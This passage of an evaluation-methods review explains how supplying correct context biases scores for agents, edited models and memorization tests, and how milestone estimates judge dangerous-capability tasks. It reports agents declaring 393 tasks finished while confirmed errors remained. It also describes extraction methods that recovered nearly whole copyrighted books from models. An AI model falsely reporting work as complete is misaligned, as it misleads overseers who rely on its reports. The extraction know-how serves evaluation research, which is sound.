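Deleting those failures was harmless because they had changed nothing. But when an agent books the wrong venue, deleting the error from the transcript doesn't undo the booking. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied 319 cases in which an agent filling in something like a weekly plan had entered a wrong value. Two-thirds of the way through the task, GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 took over and was scored on the next few entries that were still missing or wrong.

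The new model got 50% of these entries right when the history was unchanged. The researchers then edited the transcript so that the first agent appeared to have entered the correct value, while the plan still contained the wrong one. The score fell to 44%. In another condition, they left the mistake visible and added a note that pointed it out and gave the correct value. This raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. Most of the gain came from the entry the note named.

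Both edits gave the model the same correct value, but one also included a false statement that the work was done. The model may have scored lower because it used the transcript to determine what remained to do. However, the other entries accounted for more of the loss than the falsified one, and the researchers have no explanation for that.

The researchers also varied the environment in AppWorld, a benchmark where agents operate everyday applications such as email. Each run stopped at the first change to the application's data. The researchers then chose independently whether that change took effect and whether the message to the agent reported success. Agents completed the whole task at the following rates.

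| | Message reports failure | Message reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Change has not taken effect | 45% | 28% |
| Change has taken effect | 38% | 49% |

When the message was true, the rates were similar whether or not the step had already been done (49% and 45%). These models could mostly redo one missing step if they knew it was missing. A false report of success lowered their rate by 17 points. An evaluator who pastes a correct step into a transcript therefore has to make the same change in the test environment, or the score may understate what the model can do.

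The pattern held clearly in six of the eight models tested in AppWorld. However, nearly all of them were continuing another model's run, and they might treat their own history differently. In the weekly-plan runs from which the researchers drew their cases, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, but 393 of these still contained a wrong value that the environment had confirmed as entered. No error message had prompted the agent to check again.

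### Do reasoning models recover better?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and their developers use reinforcement learning to train them to do this well. In the running-total task, they seemed immune to self-conditioning. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. GPT-5, a reasoning model now more than a year old, could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy.

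Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the immunity. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding, which may weaken its tendency to produce the most likely continuation of the text. Or the model may think about each turn afresh because the system deletes its reasoning from earlier turns. In support of the second explanation, the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and models without reasoning also improved when the researchers removed older turns from the context. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals did not reliably help, and some made new arithmetic errors while checking.

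Deleting old turns is easy in this task because the model needs only the latest total from them. An agent that has been changing files for an hour needs to know what it changed, so the immunity may not extend to agent work. Sinha and colleagues also did not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the deleted working.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) looked at reinforcement learning more directly. It changed a single digit in each of 193 partly finished solutions and had a model continue them. Before reinforcement learning, the model recovered from the wrong digit 8.8% of the time. Pushing it toward longer answers raised this to 17.9% at best, but pushing harder lowered it to 7.3%, because the answers began to drift or reached the length limit. Reinforcement learning strengthened recovery in a way that extra length alone did not, even in answers with no phrase announcing a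 correction.

In agent tasks the benefit is less dependable. Wang and colleagues trained models in six combinations of model and task, rewarding only the final outcome. The success rate in runs with at least one error rose in four combinations and fell in two. For Qwen3-8B it rose from 8% to 21% in ALFWorld but fell from 49% to 26% on mathematics problems with a code interpreter. When they also rewarded the model for commands that ran properly, the rates were 52% and 54%. On visual tasks with a smaller model, however, recovery was worse with the extra reward than before any training. These rates mix two effects, since training also changes which runs contain errors. Still, they suggest that recovery depends on which behaviour is rewarded, not just on whether a model has practised on its own output.

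It also matters whether an agent fixes all of its errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60% of the tasks when they recovered from every error and about 21% when they recovered from none. Recovering from only some was no better, at 18%. Agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type as an earlier one, but from only 47.5% of those of a different type. The paper's explanation is that recovering once helps with similar errors later. If so, a corrected mistake can be a useful example, whereas the uncorrected mistakes in the running-total task only did harm. But some types of error may be easy to fix every time, which would produce the same figures.

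Exposure bias persists in its original form when models are still trained on text they didn't write. Developers often train a small reasoning model to copy the written reasoning of a larger one, a method called distillation. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) compared the predictions that a distilled 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made on its own reasoning with those it made on its teacher's. The two sets of predictions moved further apart as the reasoning got longer. The comparison measured drift, not wrong answers, but Lamb and colleagues saw the same kind of drift in speech synthesis in 2016.

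Training without teacher forcing can reverse the gap. He and colleagues tested one text generator that had never been trained with teacher forcing, and its predictions were slightly better after its own text than after real text. The model was weak, but the result suggests that ground-truth context could sometimes understate ability. A model trained mostly on its own steps might perform worse after a human's correct step because that step differs from those it was trained on.

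### Teacher forcing in tests of knowledge editing

The closest controlled comparison of the two modes comes from knowledge editing, which alters a model's weights to change its answer to a particular question without retraining it. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers, then asked the same questions again. Earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96%, but under realistic testing the average for Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model, was 38.5%.

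New and harder questions were not the main reason. When Yang and colleagues applied both kinds of test to the same edited models on the same questions, the averages across three models were 95.6% and 38.9%. The two tests differ in four ways:

- The usual test asks the bare question, while the realistic one puts task instructions before it.
- The usual test uses teacher forcing, while the realistic one lets the model run freely.
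- The usual test cuts the answer off at the length of the reference answer, while the realistic one lets the model decide when to stop.
- The usual test scores the share of tokens that match the reference, while the realistic one has another model judge whether the answer is right.

Yang and colleagues varied these separately on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b. The table below orders their results so that each column keeps all the changes to its left. Of the five methods, FT-M fine-tunes some of the weights, ROME and MEMIT overwrite the place where a fact appears to be stored, and GRACE and WISE add extra components to hold the new facts.

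| Method | Usual test | Instructions added | Free running | Judged by a model | Model decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 93.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| ROME | 98.5% | 93.0% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | 96.5% | 90.7% | 78.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| GRACE | 99.8% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 90.8% | 83.8% | 59.2% | 48.2% | 10.8% |

The second and third columns of figures differ only in teacher forcing. Removing it lowered ROME's score by 8 points, WISE's by 25, and GRACE's from 41.2% to 3.6%. On bare questions the drops were smaller. ROME went from 98.5% to 96.7%, WISE from 90.8% to 76.5%, and GRACE hardly changed. A model that gets almost every token right has few mistakes to carry forward, so correcting them makes little difference.

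Most of GRACE's apparent partial success, 41.2%, probably came from the supplied tokens. Liu and colleagues found the same effect with names whose first word gives away the rest. They also criticize a more generous test, which supplies two complete answers and checks only which one the model assigns the higher probability. An edited model can pass this test even if the answer it generates unaided has changed to something else.

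The gap stayed large after 1,000 successive edits to the same model. WISE on Llama-2-7b-chat then scored 80% on the usual test and 20% on the realistic one.

### Answer length as a hidden hint

For most of these methods, letting the model stop on its own lowered scores more than removing teacher forcing did. The effect was largest on bare questions. With free running and a model as judge, ROME scored 95.4% when the evaluators cut its answers at the reference length and 47.8% when they did not, a loss of 48 points. Switching from teacher forcing to free running on the same kind of question lowered its score by 2 points. Without the cut, FT-M dropped from 100% to 20.2%, and WISE from 70.0% to 4.6%.

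Cutting a model's answer to the length of the reference answer is a form of help that is easy to overlook, because it adds nothing to the text the model reads. But it requires having the correct answer, and it hides whatever the model would have written next. Edited models often kept going. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The usual test would have scored only the correct first part.

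How serious this is depends on who uses the answer. A person who sees Röntgen's name five times still learns who won the prize, but a program that expects a single name may fail. In the April example, even a careful reader couldn't tell which date to believe. A strict judge marks both answers wrong, so the realistic score may somewhat understate what a person could get out of the model.

The share of the loss that comes from removing teacher forcing also depends on the rest of the test. Instructions increased the loss from free running but helped the models to stop, so ROME lost 23 points at the stopping stage instead of 48. So no single correction factor could turn a teacher-forced score into a realistic one, even for one model and one set of questions.

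The percentages are weak evidence about current models. Yang and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters just after editing had disturbed their weights, whereas developers train chat models to finish an answer and stop. The answers were also only a few tokens long, so mistakes had little room to build up. The method of changing one condition at a time does carry over, because an evaluator who compares only the two complete tests can't tell which kind of help produced the difference.

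### Recorded sessions and live websites

Tests of web agents combine several of these problems. An evaluator can score an agent against recordings of people carrying out tasks on websites. At each step, the evaluator shows the agent the page the person saw and the person's actions so far, and counts the agent's next action as correct if it matches the recording. This is teacher forcing with clicks and searches in place of tokens. In a live test, the agent works through the whole task itself, and the evaluator checks whether it completed the task.

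If an agent matches the recording at 90% of steps and its mismatches are independent, it will match every step on about 35% of ten-step tasks. Its success rate on a live site could be well below or well above 35%.

It could be lower because a recording puts the agent back on the right page after every mistake. In one WebShop failure that Sinha and colleagues examined, the agent got stuck in an endless loop, rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. On a recording, it would have lost a point for the first bad search and then seen the next page the person visited. The 90% also doesn't cover any pages that the agent would have reached by mistake.

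The live score could be higher because there is usually more than one way through a website. If the person searched for a product by name and the agent opens the right category from a menu, both will find it, but the agent's action is marked wrong because it doesn't match the recording. Sinha and colleagues raise the same problem for agent tasks generally, where a model can depart from a supplied plan and still be right. A live test also lets an agent go back after a wrong click, perhaps losing only a few seconds. Better agents will probably be better at finding other routes and recovering from mistakes, so matching a recording is likely to understate their ability more than it did for earlier agents.

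## What do memorization studies show about text a model continues from a true beginning?

In a test of whether a model can recite a page of *The Great Gatsby*, only one continuation is correct, and anyone with the book can check it word for word. By contrast, a recording of one person using a website makes a poor answer key, because other routes may work just as well. For memorized text, researchers have worked out exactly how a score based on a true beginning relates to what the model writes when it runs freely.

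### With and without the original

The standard test of memorization is discoverable extraction, which checks whether a model can reproduce a training passage when given its true beginning. A researcher splits 100 tokens of training text into a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens (about 38 words) each. The model continues the prefix with greedy decoding, and the passage counts as extracted if the next 50 tokens match the suffix exactly. AI companies often report the share of passages extracted when they release a model.

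People who don't have the original text can't run this test, but they may still get training text out of a model with other prompts. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call such text extractable and ask how much less of it there is than text that models recite from true prefixes. Earlier work suggested there was far less. Many models recited about 1% of their training data when given true prefixes, while an attempt without them verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of GPT-2's. But the smaller figure counts only outputs that researchers confirmed by hand with web searches, so the attempt may have recovered far more.

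Nasr and colleagues prompted open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, then searched the full training data for matches of at least 50 tokens with the models' output. They could compare the results with a list of passages from earlier tests that used true prefixes for only one model, GPT-Neo 6B.

| | Recovered from random snippets | Not recovered from random snippets |
|---|---|---|
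| Recited from true prefix | 1,799 | 3,211 |
| Not recited from true prefix | 618 | 11,019 |

The true prefixes revealed 5,010 passages, about twice as many as the 2,417 revealed by random snippets. Just over a third of the passages that the model recited from a true prefix also appeared in its output without one. Ground-truth context therefore overstated what an outsider had obtained, but by far less than the earlier figures implied. The outsider's total also depends on how much text they generate. Reaching this total took several hundred billion tokens of output, and the models were still producing new training text at a nearly steady rate.

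The 618 passages in the bottom row are harder to explain, since the model produced them when prompted with random snippets but not with their own beginnings. Nasr and colleagues suspect the cause is greedy decoding, which generates only one continuation from each beginning.

### The chance of one exact passage

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a single greedy attempt failing on a memorized passage. Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right. At the next position the correct token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding took a different one and the text never matched again. If the correct token had been chosen there, the most likely token would have been correct at every later position. With sampling, the model produces the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

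They therefore replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. If $p_z$ is the chance that a model recites the suffix of a passage $z$ in one try, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent tries is $1-(1-p_z)^n$. To make that chance at least $p$, one needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

tries, and Hayes and colleagues then call the passage $(n,p)$-discoverably extractable.

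An evaluator can calculate $p_z$ without generating any text, by feeding the model the true passage and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each correct token of the suffix. This is teacher forcing, but as in the earlier three-token example, the product is exactly the probability that the model recites the suffix when it runs freely from the same prefix, because the text so far matches the true passage as long as the recital is correct. Exposure bias affects only text generated after the model departs from the passage, so it can't distort $p_z$.

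The evaluator must calculate the teacher-forced probabilities with the same sampling settings the model uses to generate text. Many of these studies use top-k sampling with k set to 40, which keeps only the 40 most likely tokens at each position and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Under this setting, a passage has zero probability if any of its tokens ranks below 40th. Hayes and colleagues checked the calculation by having a model write 1,000 free continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated ones.

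Suppose a model gives each of the 50 tokens in a suffix a probability of 0.95. It recites the suffix in 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 7.7%, of tries, and 29 tries give a 90% chance of at least one success. Small changes in the probability per token make a very large difference:

| Probability of each token | Chance in one try | Tries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 29 |
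| 0.90 | 0.5% | 446 |
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | about 161,000 |

In all four rows, the correct token is always the most likely one, so greedy decoding reproduces the suffix every time and teacher-forced accuracy is 100%. The standard test would therefore overstate what a person who samples once is likely to see. In the Pythia example, by contrast, the test recorded a failure even though one try in six succeeds.

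Both errors show up in larger samples. On 10,000 passages from a collection of company emails, the greedy rate for Pythia 2.8B was 1.3%, but with enough tries the rate rose to 9.04%. If success must be nearly certain (99.9%), however, it takes more than 169 tries per passage for the rate to reach 1.3%. Greedy decoding can also rank models in the wrong order. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of tries.

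### Whole books from open models

Copyright lawsuits have since pushed researchers to measure memorization for particular books instead of on average. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that developers had used to train several of the models. The researchers picked half of the books at random and chose the rest to include popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

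They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the model's probability of producing the last 50 tokens (the suffix) given the first 50. A passage counted as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix.

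Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, could recite only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. But its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and still 43% when the researchers counted only passages it would recite at least half the time. Its coverage of *Sandman Slim*, by one of the writers suing Meta, was below 0.4%.

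For books between these extremes, coverage depended heavily on the length of the prefix. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50 true tokens before each suffix and nearly 80% with 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words. To check whether a long prefix makes any text easier to guess, the researchers ran the same test on a novel published in 2025, after the model's training. Coverage was zero at every prefix length, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, so the longer prefixes were bringing out text that the model had stored. Still, the measured amount of memorization depends on how much of the book the evaluator supplies.

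Coverage also doesn't measure how much of a book a model could write by itself. Every window starts from fresh true text, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the next. Cooper and colleagues point out that a person who wanted to copy a book this way would already need at least half of it. Some passages would take about 1,000 tries, and nothing would indicate which output was correct.

Llama 3.1 70B, running freely from the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, wrote out nearly the whole 304-page book. The similarity to the original was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Before long, the model was working almost entirely from its own earlier output. It tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program helped a little by inserting the next chapter number.

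No one would have predicted this from the probabilities of single passages. If a book had 2,000 passages and a model recited each with a probability of 99%, sampling would produce the whole book without an error about twice in a billion tries. But the researchers used beam search, which avoids most unlucky draws. The model also continued correctly after small departures from the text, such as a skipped line or a change in formatting, any of which would have ended an exact match. *Harry Potter* was an extreme case, and the researchers do not expect the same from most of the books they tested.

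### Memory, guesswork and practical reach

A model can continue a text correctly without having memorized it, because some text is easy to guess. In the plainest case, the prompt contains the answer. A chat model asked to repeat a passage does so equally well whether or not the passage was in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each result with the model's performance on similar text that it cannot have seen in training.

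In one study, OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, was tested on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles written later. When the suffix was 10 tokens long, the model completed 7.5% of the passages it had seen and 1.8% of those it had not, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been guesswork. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Short completions are therefore more likely than long ones to overstate what a model remembers.

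The same comparison can detect memorization that is far too weak to use. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues took their baseline from a newer book by the same author and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of the novel. But only 12.3% of the novel was in passages that the model would reproduce exactly, with 95% probability, within 100,000 tries from the true prefix. The least likely passages that counted as memorized would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> tries. At a thousand tries a second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Teacher forcing measures such probabilities easily because it doesn't require the model to generate the text, but no user would ever see the model produce these passages.

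### What exact matching misses

Exact matching counts a continuation as a failure if even one space is misplaced. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, also counted near-copies, which they defined as continuations that differ from the 50-token suffix by at most five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens.

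In principle, teacher forcing can measure near-copies too, because it gives an exact probability for any one string, and an evaluator could add up the probabilities of every near-copy. But there are more than a trillion ways to replace just one or two of the 50 tokens, too many to score individually. Sampling free continuations gives an unbiased estimate of the total, but can take around 100,000 samples for a single passage. Cooper and colleagues instead adapted beam search to follow the likeliest continuations and add up the exact probabilities of the near-copies among them. This gives a lower bound, since the search misses some near-copies, and takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

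Llama 1 13B produces the exact text of one passage of *The Great Gatsby* 14% of the time. It produces either the exact text or one of the near-copies that the search found at least 72% of the time. The next table shows how many of 10,000 Wikipedia passages OLMo 2 32B could recite from its training data under each way of counting.

| | Exact copies only | Near-copies included |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
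| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test (top left cell) found less than a quarter of the passages that the most inclusive count did. Rates stayed close to zero on articles written after the model's training, so the looser criterion was not simply counting guesses.

Exact matching missed 1,606 of the 4,324 passages from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 2 70B could reproduce word for word or nearly so. In 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero because at some position the correct token was not among the model's 40 most likely. The differences were often trivial. One passage that the model reproduced about 78% of the time differed by an extra space after a dash. The undercount was much smaller for the weaker Llama 2 7B, at 76 passages.

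### Long passages from production models

The models that companies offer to the public are harder to test this way, because a chat model tends to answer a prompt instead of continuing it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, studied four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short piece of true text from the start of a book, typically a sentence or two, and then repeatedly asked it to go on. Everything after the opening came from the model. They counted only text that followed the order of the book in nearly exact blocks of at least 100 words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

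| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Each row is a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% is weak evidence of how much of the book it had memorized. None of the four is a current model.

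A block of 9,070 words is about 12,000 tokens. If a model got one token in a thousand wrong and could never return to the text after an error, its chance of reproducing the whole block would be about 6 in a million. So the model either made errors much less often or returned to the text after small ones. The measure allows for some recovery because it joins stretches of matching text across gaps of up to ten words.

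Ahmed and colleagues tested 13 books, and in most experiments they recovered 10% or less of the book. Typically, a model reproduced part of the first chapter and then wrote its own text using the book's characters and plot. Given the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the correct characters and forest setting, but no matching block of text was long enough to count as recovered.

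A model that departs from a book's text in the first chapter may still have memorized later chapters. When the researchers restarted GPT-4.1 from the true first sentence of every chapter, they recovered more text than when they gave it only the book's opening. They also put more effort into those runs in other ways, so the added true text may not account for the whole gain. Still, a failed attempt to recite a book from its opening can clearly understate how much of it the model has memorized. The restarted runs show only what someone who already has the first sentence of every chapter could recover.

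### From reciting a text to carrying out a task

An evaluator could score a task in the same way, by calculating the probability that a model writes out a known correct solution. Some evaluators do this with a golden solution, which is a human-written correct path through a task. The number would be exact for that one solution, but it would underestimate how often the model succeeds whenever other solutions also work. Suppose 1,000 different programs would solve a problem and a model writes each of them with a probability of 0.05%. The model succeeds half the time, but its score on any one program is 0.05%. In the *Gatsby* example, allowing five small edits raised the probability from 14% to at least 72%, and two working programs may differ by much more than that, with hardly a line in common.

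Llama 3.1 70B writes fluent English, but it gave every original passage in the novel from 2025 a probability below one in a hundred trillion. A tiny probability for one particular text is hardly evidence about whether the model could write a different text that serves the same purpose.

The prefix creates a bias in the opposite direction, because it is information that a user may not have. Someone who can supply the 800 true tokens before every passage of *Beloved* already has a copy of the book. Likewise, if a model completes a dangerous document from its true first half, the result applies to someone who already has that half, and who needs the model less than someone who starts with only a goal. But some true beginnings are easy to find. The first sentence of a famous novel is public, and in some runs it was enough to recover nearly all of the book. How much a true beginning inflates a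 result therefore depends on whether the people of concern could have found or written it themselves.

Someone who makes many tries would also have to recognise a correct answer. Hayes and colleagues note that someone who extracts a credit card number can check it by other means, which makes one success in many tries valuable. In the example with 50 tokens, each with probability 0.95, 29 tries give such a person a 90% chance of getting the right text and knowing it. Someone who can't check and picks one of the 29 outputs at random still has a 7.7% chance of having the right text.

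## Can an agent's success rate be estimated by starting it from correct intermediate states?

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed four methods for estimating how often an agent would complete a dangerous task unaided, even if it succeeds too rarely for evaluators to see a single success. Scoring a golden solution is the last resort among them. All but the simplest method supply some ground-truth context and then correct for it with a formula. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared two of the corrected estimates with the success rates of real agents and found that both were too low.

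### Four estimates and their order

Evaluators start with end-to-end runs and estimate the success rate $P$ as

$$P \approx \frac{\text{number of successes}}{\text{number of trials}}.$$

This assumes nothing about how the agent works, but it gives only zero when success is too rare to show up in the trials.

If no run succeeds, the evaluators turn to milestones. They divide the task into $n$ milestones, start the agent at each one as if it had completed all the earlier ones, and count how often it completes the next. Writing $M_i$ for the completion of milestone $i$, they multiply the rates:

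$$P = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}P(M_{i+1}\mid M_i).$$

Phuong and colleagues gave the agent a golden start, in which a human-written solution had already completed the earlier milestones. They also used a Bayesian calculation to add an upper limit to the estimate. Højmark and colleagues mostly started the agent from the model's own work, chosen at random from runs that had passed the previous milestone.

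Where the agent fails at a milestone too, the evaluators use expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, the model writes $N$ possible messages. The evaluators sort these from most to least probable according to the model, and a human expert takes the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert takes number $i_j$ on the list at step $j$ of $k$ steps, the estimate is

$$P \approx \prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}.$$

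An expert who takes the first, third and second message in three successive steps gets 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1 in 144.

If that fails as well, the evaluators calculate the probability that the model would write out the golden solution:

$$P \approx \prod_{j}P(x_j\mid x_{<j},c_{<j}).$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th token of the human-written actions, including any reasoning between them, and $c_{<j}$ is everything else in the context up to that point, such as instructions and tool output. Researchers use the same teacher-forced scoring on memorized text.

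### What milestones gain

An estimate can be wrong because it varies widely from one experiment to the next (variance) or because it is too high or too low on average (bias). More runs reduce variance but not bias. The argument for milestones is that they reduce variance.

Suppose an agent must complete two steps in order and succeeds at each one time in 20. Its true success rate on the whole task is 1 in 400. In 100 end-to-end runs, about 95 will fail at the first step and provide no information about the second, and there is a 78% chance that no run succeeds. An evaluator could instead run the first step 100 times and then start the agent 100 times from a completed first step. This takes about as much computation, provided that failed end-to-end runs carry on to the end, and gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one success at both steps. Multiplying the two measured success rates gives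 the milestone estimate of the overall rate. In ten million simulated experiments, its variance was 9.5 times lower than that of the end-to-end estimate.

Højmark and colleagues also prove that milestones never increase the variance if the task really does have to go through them. Let $p$ be the success rate on the whole task and $p_i$ the rate at milestone $i$. With $N$ end-to-end runs, or $N$ runs per milestone, the variances are

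$$\frac{p^2}{N}\left(\frac1p-1\right)\quad\text{and roughly}\quad\frac{p^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{p_i}-1\right).$$

In the example, the bracket on the left is 399 and the sum on the right is 38, so the ratio is 10.5. This is slightly above the simulated 9.5 because the formula leaves out some small terms.

The advantage grows as success becomes rarer, and most of it comes from the first few milestones. In simulations, eight milestones were nearly as good as sixteen. Engineers use a closely related method, subset simulation, to estimate very small probabilities of failure.

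### A test on ten tasks

To check for bias, Højmark and his co-authors needed tasks on which the agent succeeded often enough to measure its true success rate. They chose ten in which each step depends on the previous step's result, which should suit the milestone method. In one, the agent follows a trail of puzzles from file to file. In another, it calculates how long a champion marathon runner would take to reach the Moon. GPT-4o did six of the tasks and the older GPT-3.5 did four.

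They ran each task 100 times from start to finish, and each milestone 100 times. The agent had to submit intermediate answers, so they could grade the end-to-end runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in the right order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. The upper limit in the table is the top of the 97.5% confidence interval around the milestone estimate.

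| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | True rate, strict | True rate, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying a script | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging a program | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz number sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
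| Food sales data | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict grading, nine of the ten true rates fell inside the intervals. Under outcome grading, seven fell outside, all above the upper limit.

The true rates come from only 100 runs, so the narrow misses on the marathon and Collatz tasks could be chance. The misses on the scavenger hunt and the freon task were too large to be chance, with true rates 31 and 26 percentage points above the upper limit. Running each milestone 1,000 times would only have produced a narrower interval around the same wrong value.

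### Successes that milestones leave out

In the scavenger hunt, a third of runs reached the right final answer without meeting the strict standard. The milestone formula leaves these runs out because it multiplies the chances of completing each step in one prescribed sequence.

The steps of a task can sometimes be done in more than one order. In one of DeepMind's tasks, an agent could install web software before or after signing up for an online service, but the milestones allowed only one order. Similarly, a programmer with several bugs to fix can start with any of them.

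An agent can also skip a step. One of the ten tasks had a step with 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed everything before it could still guess correctly one time in 12. This matters most when success is rare, which is when evaluators need milestones. If an agent does the earlier work correctly 1% of the time and always gets the last step right when it does, the milestone estimate is 1%. But if it guesses the last step from 12 options the rest of the time, its true success rate is above 9%.

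Other runs take a route that nobody foresaw. On a speed calculation, a model worked in marathons per hour when the milestones used kilometres per hour. Sometimes a model completes a milestone but the grader can't tell, because the model doesn't submit its answer or submits it in the wrong format.

Milestones work best when there is little choice in how to complete a task. To set up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, an agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address, in that order. Højmark and colleagues expect fewer tasks to fit this pattern as evaluations become more complex. Like recordings of people using websites, a fixed list of milestones probably underestimates stronger agents more than weaker ones.

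### What the agent starts from

Under strict grading, the estimate missed the true success rate on only one task, in which the agent modifies a script, runs it, and modifies it again depending on the output. Only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven solutions looked poor. Every attempt at the second milestone started from one of these seven, and the overall estimate was 0.1%, compared with a true rate of 1%. When the researchers repeated the second milestone from a golden start, which uses a human's work, the estimate rose to 4.3%. If the agent passes the first milestone about 7% of the time, these figures imply that it completed the second more than half the time when it started from a human's work, but only about 1% of the time when it started from its own.

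A model's poor intermediate work can do this much harm because a milestone check tests only the submitted answer. A script that prints the right number passes, even if it is so badly organised that the agent can hardly modify it. The transcript may also contain mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues found that errors in a model's context lower its accuracy on later steps. A golden start removes both problems, which makes the task easier.

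It is less clear which of the two estimates was closer to the truth, because the "true" rate of 1% comes from a single success in 100 runs. If the actual rate were 4.3%, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing at most one success.

An end-to-end run also builds on the model's own earlier work, so starting from that work does not in itself distort the estimate. However, 100 attempts from seven starting points are not independent. If good solutions are rare and none of the seven is one, all 100 attempts are less likely to succeed, and the confidence interval does not account for this.

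Golden starts can also make an estimate too low, and early experiments by the same researchers found errors in both directions. Underestimates can occur when whatever makes an agent succeed at one step also makes it succeed at the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. Suppose everything goes right for the agent in 5% of runs, perhaps because it happened to choose a good approach, and everything goes wrong in the rest. Evaluators who test two steps separately, each from a prepared state, will measure 5% for both and multiply them to get 0.25%, although the true rate is 5%.

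Models can score much higher on single decisions when given the correct history than on whole tasks they must complete themselves. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, fine-tuned four small models as customer-support agents and tested them on 542 single decisions, supplying the correct conversation up to each one. The models succeeded on 41% to 55% of these. When they had to continue from their own replies, the best model completed 8 of the 77 conversations that required tools, and a second judge, which also checked for policy violations and missing information, accepted none.

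Part of that gap arises because every decision in a conversation has to be right. The median conversation contains six decisions, and a model that gets each one right 55% of the time will get all six right about 3% of the time, which is between the two results for whole conversations, 10% and zero. The score for single decisions is therefore much too high as an estimate of success on whole conversations, but multiplying the probabilities for each decision, as the milestone method does, removes most of the error. The test of whole conversations may also have been too strict, because it rejected any tool call that didn't match the reference exactly.

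### When every milestone attempt fails

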